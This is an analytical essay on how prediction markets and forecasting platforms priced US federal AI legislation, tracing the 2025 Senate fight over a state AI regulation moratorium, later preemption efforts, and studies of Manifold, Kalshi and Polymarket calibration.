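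Most observers still expected the provision to fail. On June 19 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wrote that it "looks doomed" in the Senate. Vice President JD Vance and Republican Senator John Cornyn had also predicted that the Senate would strip it out. The parliamentarian approved it on June 21. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes a lobbyist who opposed the moratorium as saying that "shocking would be an understatement".

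On June 26 the parliamentarian reopened the decision, and Republicans revised the text again so that states would risk their share of the $42.45 billion only if they accepted some of the new $500 million. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, still saw two Byrd Rule problems in the June 30 text.

By then, votes were as great an obstacle as procedure. If every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could remove it. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking Thune to take it out, and two more Republicans had voiced concerns. Blackburn then agreed to a compromise that limited the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI doubted that the exemptions would protect those laws. According to the Center for American Progress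 (2025), Blackburn later turned against the amendment, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. Republican opponents had warned about deepfakes, lost jobs and states' rights, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

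### A 63% forecast before a 99–1 vote

The highest forecast from the last days of the fight came from Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, not from Manifold. Around June 30, Sentinel's forecasters put the chance that some form of moratorium would pass at 63%, with individual estimates from 50% to 85% (*Iran ceasefire holding, AI regulation moratorium watered down, US executive power unhobbled*, 2025).

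The forecasters had reasons for their 63% estimate, although it looks badly wrong after the Senate vote. The provision had already passed the House and the parliamentarian's review. A reader of the Sentinel post noted that only 8% to 25% of amendments pass in the long series of votes before a budget bill, although the reader thought this one had a better chance than most. Opponents also worried that Thune would restore the moratorium through a final amendment filled with Republican priorities.

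The moratorium may have had a chance of passing, despite the 99–1 vote to remove it. Nearly all of its supporters must have voted for removal, presumably because they knew by then that they had lost. T_W argued in *Senate strikes potential AI moratorium* that the five-year version might have passed narrowly if Blackburn had not changed course. That is speculation, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that 99 senators had opposed the moratorium all along.

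Traders who relied on the Byrd Rule made money, although their reasoning was only partly right. As they expected, the House text had to be rewritten to meet the rule. But the moratorium passed the review, and senators then removed it by an ordinary vote.

### Which moratorium?

Each rewrite also made it less clear what traders were betting on. Austin's rules referred to "this provision", meaning the House committee's text. After Cruz changed it, a trader asked whether the current version would count and got no answer in the comments. The Senate vote made the question irrelevant, and the market resolved NO on July 16.

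The dispute went further on Bayesian's 2025 Manifold market, *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, which drew 100 traders and Ṁ47,000. On June 16 Bayesian said that a penalty so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI would count as a ban, but a provision that merely discouraged regulation would not. On June 27 Bayesian added that the market would resolve NO if the penalty was $500 million per state or less. At $40 billion per state, it might resolve YES, but Bayesian would have to look into it. If the outcome was too ambiguous, the market would probably resolve N/A.

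The late-June text fell between those figures. The $42.45 billion program averages about $850 million per state. A state could avoid the risk by refusing the new money, which would have averaged only $10 million per state. The compromise also cut the term from ten years to five. If this version had become law, NO or N/A would have been easier to defend than YES.

Another Manifold creator, AdamK, would have reached a different result. AdamK's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025), opened after the Senate vote, says the final version would have resolved it YES. The table compares the questions.

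| Question | What would count | Probability of YES |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's market | The House committee's provision, signed into law by July 14 | – |
| Bayesian's market | A ten-year ban, or a penalty severe enough to work as one | 1% after the Senate vote |
| Sentinel | Any form of moratorium in the budget bill | 63% around June 30 |
| Good Judgment Open | Any length, including conditions on funding; Senate passage was enough | 3%, date uncertain |
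| Metaculus | Five years or more, signed into law | 0.1% after the Senate vote |

The last two rows refer to Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), which opened on June 6, and Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), which opened the day before the vote. Most of the low numbers are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because anyone could put the chance near zero once the Senate had voted. Sentinel's 63% is the only price in the table that clearly dates from before the outcome was known. It is for the broadest kind of moratorium, so a much lower price on Austin's or Bayesian's market at the same time would not contradict it.

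### The defense bill and the executive order

On November 20, 2025, Republicans tried again, with a late push to add preemption to the annual defense bill (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). That month, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. The defense bill still passed without preemption, as UBS noted in a June 2026 report on Congress.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It called for an AI Litigation Task Force, which Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* describes as a way to challenge strict state laws such as California's and Colorado's. The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The order instructed federal agencies, but state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them.

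Eric Neyman's Manifold market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) required a federal law. After a trader asked about executive actions that might discourage states from regulating, Neyman ruled out executive orders on November 19, three weeks before Trump signed this one. AdamK's rules were looser. A court ruling that state AI regulation was broadly unconstitutional could count, as could executive action that cost states enough federal money.

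Neyman's definition was otherwise broad. It included laws that penalized states for regulating AI without forbidding them to, and laws that preempted only some kinds of AI regulation. Some version of the summer moratorium could therefore have resolved Neyman's market YES but not Bayesian's. But the definition excluded a federal AI law that overrode conflicting state rules only by implication.

The Manifold market was at 38% in an earlier snapshot, when only six people had traded on it. That price appears to predate Neyman's ruling on executive orders. The latest recorded price is 24%, from a snapshot stored on March 24, 2026, with 13 traders and about Ṁ2,300 in volume. One would expect the price to fall after the defense bill failed to deliver preemption, but in a market this small a few bets could account for the change.

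By June 2026 Blackburn was leading new Senate talks on preemption, and the House had a draft called the Great American AI Act. Neyman's question runs until the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and even a narrow preemption clause in this year's defense bill would be enough for it to resolve YES.

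## Other forecasters and studies of market accuracy

### Forecasts of a federal AI law in 2025

By mid-December 2025, Kalshi's contract had fallen to 1¢ on Robinhood, and forecasters needed little skill to predict that Congress would pass no broad AI law that year. Forecasts from earlier in the year are a better test of that skill.

Metaculus users state probabilities instead of buying shares, and the site combines their probabilities into one forecast. In September 2025, the forecast from 126 users was a 5% chance that the US would pass "a federal bill on AI regulation" before 2026. The forecast was 1% by early November, when the question appeared beside Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). The TAKE IT DOWN Act had been law since May, so these forecasters must have assumed it didn't count.

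The RAND Forecasting Initiative also polls a crowd. Its question excluded executive orders, research funding and general technology laws such as privacy statutes, and the crowd's final forecast was 1%. The forecast had probably been about as low six months earlier. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a page of one member's forecasts saved in early December, shows the member's 5% forecast from June 6 next to a consensus of 1%, and lists no change in the consensus since then.

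| Forecaster | What counted | Earlier in 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | A law restricting products that use large language models | 45% in early May | 6% in late November, 1% in mid-December |
| Metaculus | "A federal bill on AI regulation" | 5% in September | 1% in early November |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A binding law aimed at AI systems | Probably about 1% in June | 1% at the close |
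| Polymarket, from Struct | Limits on release, training or use, or required human oversight | – | 0.1% in late December |
| Manifold | Legislation that substantially slows AI progress | 18% around January | 7% in mid-December |

Quiver Quantitative, a financial data site, reported Kalshi's late-November figure of 45%. That is far above RAND's 1% a month later, but much of the 45% may have reflected the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which RAND had already ruled out. The December prices are easier to compare. Manifold traders still gave a 7% chance to a law that would slow AI progress, a stricter event than the one RAND's crowd put at 1%.

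The gap was wider on questions with distant deadlines. In November 2025, 108 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. A month later, a Manifold market with six traders gave an 82% chance of testing requirements by 2028.

### How often AI bills become law

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin looked for a base rate in a poster for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, *Why is there no AI Safety Law in the United States?* They took 150 AI bills from Congress.gov, dating from 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by where they had ended up. Of these, 89 had stalled in committee, 26 had seen no action after introduction, 14 had expired and 13 were waiting on a chamber's calendar. Congress had declined one and passed three, none of them on AI safety. (These categories add up to 146, not 150.)

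The poster also gives an "action rate", the share of bills that Congress either passed or declined. It is 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for all bills. However, the poster's own counts for AI bills (4 out of 150) imply a rate of 2.7%.

Khan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to find out which bills stall, using 12 predictors that included topic, chamber and sponsor's party. Only the number of sponsors was clearly associated with stalling, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027). Whether a bill was bipartisan made no clear difference. If that p-value is not corrected for multiple comparisons, 12 independent predictors with no real effect would produce at least one p-value that small about 28% of the time.

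The right benchmark for a market on whether Congress will pass any AI bill is how often at least one passes, not the 2% pass rate per bill. Congress passed three such laws in just over eight and a half years, or about one every three years. If they pass at random times, the chance of at least one in a given year is 29%. A trader who expected a loosely worded question to count any AI law could therefore have defended a price around 29%.

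Congress passed no AI safety laws in the eight years from 2017 to 2024, but that doesn't mean the chance of one passing was zero. A common rule of thumb, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a chance of 1/10 for 2025. That may be too low, since Congress paid little attention to AI safety in the early years, or too high, since the rule starts by treating annual chances of 1% and 90% as equally plausible.

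The poster's sample must also omit many bills, since Brookings counted more than 150 AI-related bills in the 118th Congress alone. Most of the omitted bills presumably failed. But a bill whose text became law inside a defense bill may appear in the data as a failure.

### Manifold's record on resolved markets

The most detailed study of Manifold's accuracy is a LessWrong post, Expertium's *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026). Expertium used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to collect Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets. After dropping those that had lasted less than seven days or drawn fewer than three traders, about a third of the total, Expertium compared prices with outcomes at three points in each market's life:

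| When | Average price of YES minus the share that resolved YES |
|---|---|
| Three days after opening | About 8 points |
| Halfway between opening and resolution | About 6 points |
| Three days before resolution | About 1 point |

Early prices clustered around 50%, but only about 36% of all Manifold markets resolved YES.

Expertium also calculated a Brier skill score, which compares the forecasts with a forecaster who gives the base rate every time:

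skill = 1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, and one who does no better than the base rate has a score of 0. The 464 markets tagged "ai-safety" had a base rate of 24.4% and an early skill score of 0.109. Their early prices had a Brier score of 0.164, where lower is better, compared with 0.184 for answering 24.4% to every question. Three days before resolution, their Brier score had fallen to 0.063. The 298 markets on the 118th Congress did slightly better early on, with a skill score of 0.153. The benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds because nobody knew the 24.4% base rate in advance.

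The 8-point figure may not apply to questions about Congress. Expertium suspected that much of it came from 6,082 markets on users' New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16.3% of which resolved YES. The post gives skill scores by topic, but it doesn't show how much too high prices were on AI-safety or Congress questions specifically.

A commenter then found a more basic problem, look-ahead bias. Expertium had chosen markets using facts that nobody knew at the time of the forecast, such as how long a market would last. This can make accurate prices look biased. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 markets on whether something will happen by December are all priced at 20% on day three, and 20 of them eventually resolve YES, so the prices are exactly right. If five of the events happen before day seven, a filter that drops markets lasting less than a week removes those five. Of the remaining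 95 markets, 15 resolve YES, or about 16%, and a price of 20% looks 4 points too high. Laws rarely pass within a week of a market's opening, so this filter should matter less for markets on Congress than for the site as a whole.

Expertium agreed and promised an update within hours, then discovered that Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date when it resolves early. Expertium found it difficult to remove the bias while keeping the same markets at all three dates. A last edit said that Expertium planned to return the post to draft, which would hide it, and gave no corrected figures. The 8, 6 and 1 points are therefore a rough indication at best.

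An earlier discussion, *Look at this calibration S-curve from calibration.city* (2024), reached a different result. A commenter there used each market's price at its midpoint and found Manifold "basically perfectly calibrated". The data came from Calibration City, whose creator, wasabipesto, later described its data collection as brittle and incomplete. Some of the same criticism applies to this finding, because a market's midpoint also depends on when the market ends.

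Manifold's own claims are more favorable than Expertium's figures. The company calls its markets "very accurate," citing a Brier score of 0.174, and says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. But if 36% of markets resolve YES, forecasting 36% every time would score 0.230, so 0.174 is an improvement of about a quarter. An average error of 4 points also matters more for unlikely events. It makes little difference for an election with even odds, but it could raise the forecast for a law with a 5% chance of passing to 9%.

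Scores from different sites are hard to compare. *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket*, from April 2026, reports a Brier score of 0.025 for Polymarket one day before markets end, but warns against ranking it above superforecasters who scored 0.15 to 0.20 on harder questions.

### Political prices on real-money exchanges

Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013), studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. Contracts at 20¢ paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80¢ paid out 87.4%. Traders overpriced unlikely outcomes and underpriced likely ones, a pattern known as the favorite–longshot bias. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained, and much stronger in politics, where contracts at 20¢ paid out only 10.9% of the time.

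Newer and much larger data point the same way. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting the equation

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

Prices are accurate if a is 0 and b is 1, and too close to 50% if b is above 1. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to run, b was 1.73. If a is 0, a price of 20% then corresponds to a true chance of about 8%, and a price of 40% to about 33%. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, but less so, with an average b of 1.31.

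On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades, so small bettors don't seem to be the cause. Le suggests that confident partisans make large opposing bets, which cancel out and keep the price near 50%. But on Polymarket, the slope did not clearly differ between large and small trades.

On the exchanges, likely events are underpriced, while in Expertium's results the early prices of YES on Manifold seemed too high across the whole range. Both patterns suggest that a YES price below 50% was probably too high, and almost all the one-year questions on AI laws were priced below 50%. However, these studies cover elections and many other political events, and none measures AI laws separately.

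### Why YES might be too expensive

The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of traders made these markets less accurate. According to Expertium, Manifold prices in the least-traded markets were only slightly better than the base rate, and most of the improvement in accuracy came with the first Ṁ1,000 of trading. Manifold quotes research recommending at least 16 traders. But Vollmer's market on dangerous models, which stood at 41% in January 2025, had more than twice that many when it closed. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* found no meaningful link between the number of forecasts on a question and which site did better.

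Thin trading also can't explain why the errors are upward, since that requires prices to start too high. When a creator opens a market on an unlikely law at 50%, the price stays too high until someone spends mana to correct it. This explanation fits the clustering of early prices around 50% and the shrinking gap between prices and outcomes over a market's life. But it can't be the full explanation, because political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket also lean toward 50%, and those exchanges match buyers with sellers and have no creator's pool to set the opening price.

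Perhaps the people drawn to these questions wanted regulation, or spent much of their time with people who expected it. Page and Clemen mention traders who care about the price itself because they want it to signal something to the public or the media. This is plausible for AI safety, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The explanation that Page and Clemen work out in detail is tied-up capital. A trader who bets against a law has to wait until the deadline to collect, and could have used the money for something else. Let p be the price of YES, q the trader's estimate of its chance, and b the return the trader demands, so that b = 1.2 means 20%. (This b is unrelated to Le's slope.) The trader buys YES only if

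q > p × b

and buys NO only if

1 − q > (1 − p) × b.

A trader whose estimate of the chance falls between those limits does not trade. With YES at 20% and b at 1.2, the limits are 4% and 24%.

Now take a law with a true chance of 5% within a year. A NO share pays Ṁ1 with a probability of 95%, so its expected payout is Ṁ0.95. A trader who demands 20% will pay at most

0.95 / 1.2 = 0.79.

If NO costs more than that, which means YES is below about 21%, the trader has no reason to bet. YES can therefore stay at 20%, four times its true chance, even if every trader knows better. The limit depends on how long the money is tied up. The next table keeps the true chance at 5% and the required return at 20% a year:

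| Time to the deadline | Highest price of YES that is not worth betting against |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% |
| 6 months | 13% |
| 1 year | 21% |
| 2 years | 34% |
| 3 years | 45% |

This is a ceiling, not a forecast. Having to tie up capital stops people from betting the price down once an opening price or an optimistic bettor has set it at 21%, but it doesn't push the price up to that level.

Manifold's January 2025 prices partly fit the theory. Prices for mandatory evaluations, a training license and legislation slowing AI progress were all within three points of the one-year ceiling. This is suggestive, but the ceiling depends on an assumed 20% return. Vollmer's 41% was far above the ceiling, as was Kalshi's 45¢ in May, when even a required return of 20% a year would have justified only about 16¢.

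The theory works less well near the deadline. In mid-December, Vollmer's market was still at 15%. Someone who gave the ban a 1% chance could have bought NO at 85% and expected to gain about 16% in two weeks. Such a short wait can't explain why the market stayed at 15%. Either nobody was paying attention, or traders feared a last-minute executive order or an unexpected resolution.

Loans weaken the effect further. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows that the site can defend its long-term accuracy by pointing to its loan system. A loan returns part of a trader's stake before the market resolves, so less mana sits idle. If Manifold lends a share L of the price of a NO share without interest, and the trader wants 20% on the rest, the most the trader will pay is

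0.95 / (1.2 − 0.2 × L).

If a loan covers half the stake, a trader would pay at most 0.86 for NO, and the ceiling for YES falls from 21% to 14%. If it covers the whole stake, the ceiling falls to the true probability of 5%. Interest paid on open positions would also lower the ceiling. Tied-up capital therefore explains high prices better when loans were small or hard to get than when they were generous.

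Metaculus and RAND forecasters don't tie up any money. Their low forecasts for 2025 fit the theory, but forecasters also differ from bettors in other ways, such as how often they update their estimates and whether they read the rules.

### Had traders learned by 2026?

The blog Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contest included a question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety law or executive order in 2026. To count, the law or order must impose at least one new safety requirement on private AI developers or deployers, such as risk assessments or incident reporting. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capabilities, not because of a particular use or audience.

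In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26% with 34 traders, after recently trading higher. An automated account wrote that it had switched from NO to YES at about 31%, after reports that the White House was studying an order to vet new AI models before release. The price had already risen 12.4 points on the news, so it must have been near 19% before. The account also cited the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbot disclosures and age verification, although the market's criteria seem to exclude rules aimed at one kind of application.

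A duplicate of the market on Manifold stood at 37% in January, with three traders and Ṁ31 in volume. By late July, 820 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance at 21%. Metaculus listed a "watered down" executive order among the reasons for a lower forecast.

An estimate of 21% in late July is a stronger claim than it looks, because only five months remained. If a qualifying law or order was equally likely on any day, 21% over five months corresponds to about 42% over a full year. At the same daily rate, the chance should fall to about 4% by December 5 if nothing has qualified by then. Congress has passed no such law, and the chip-export measures in this year's defense bill would not count.

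Contracts that counted only enacted laws also traded high for part of 2026. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed Kalshi's contract for the new deadline at 32% in March, though it had the same narrow terms that had led the 2025 contract to resolve NO. Orrery recorded Polymarket's 2026 safety-bill contract between 26¢ and 28¢ in mid-May, but it had fallen to 13¢ by May 30, according to Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026).

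Some traders had begun to read the rules more closely. In June, another automated account bought NO on a Manifold market about mandatory licensing or vetting of "Mythos-class" models, named after Anthropic's most powerful model line. The market's probability was about 35%, but the account estimated the chance of a YES resolution at 15% to 18% because the criteria required a statute or a final agency rule and excluded the outcomes it considered most likely.

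The strongest evidence of learning is that the probability of a law or an order was about 19% before the White House news, compared with 41% on Vollmer's law-or-order question at the start of 2025. But the two questions cover different outcomes, and the earlier one had more time to run. Kalshi's 32% in March is evidence against learning, since it was for a law alone and was not raised by a pending signature on the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
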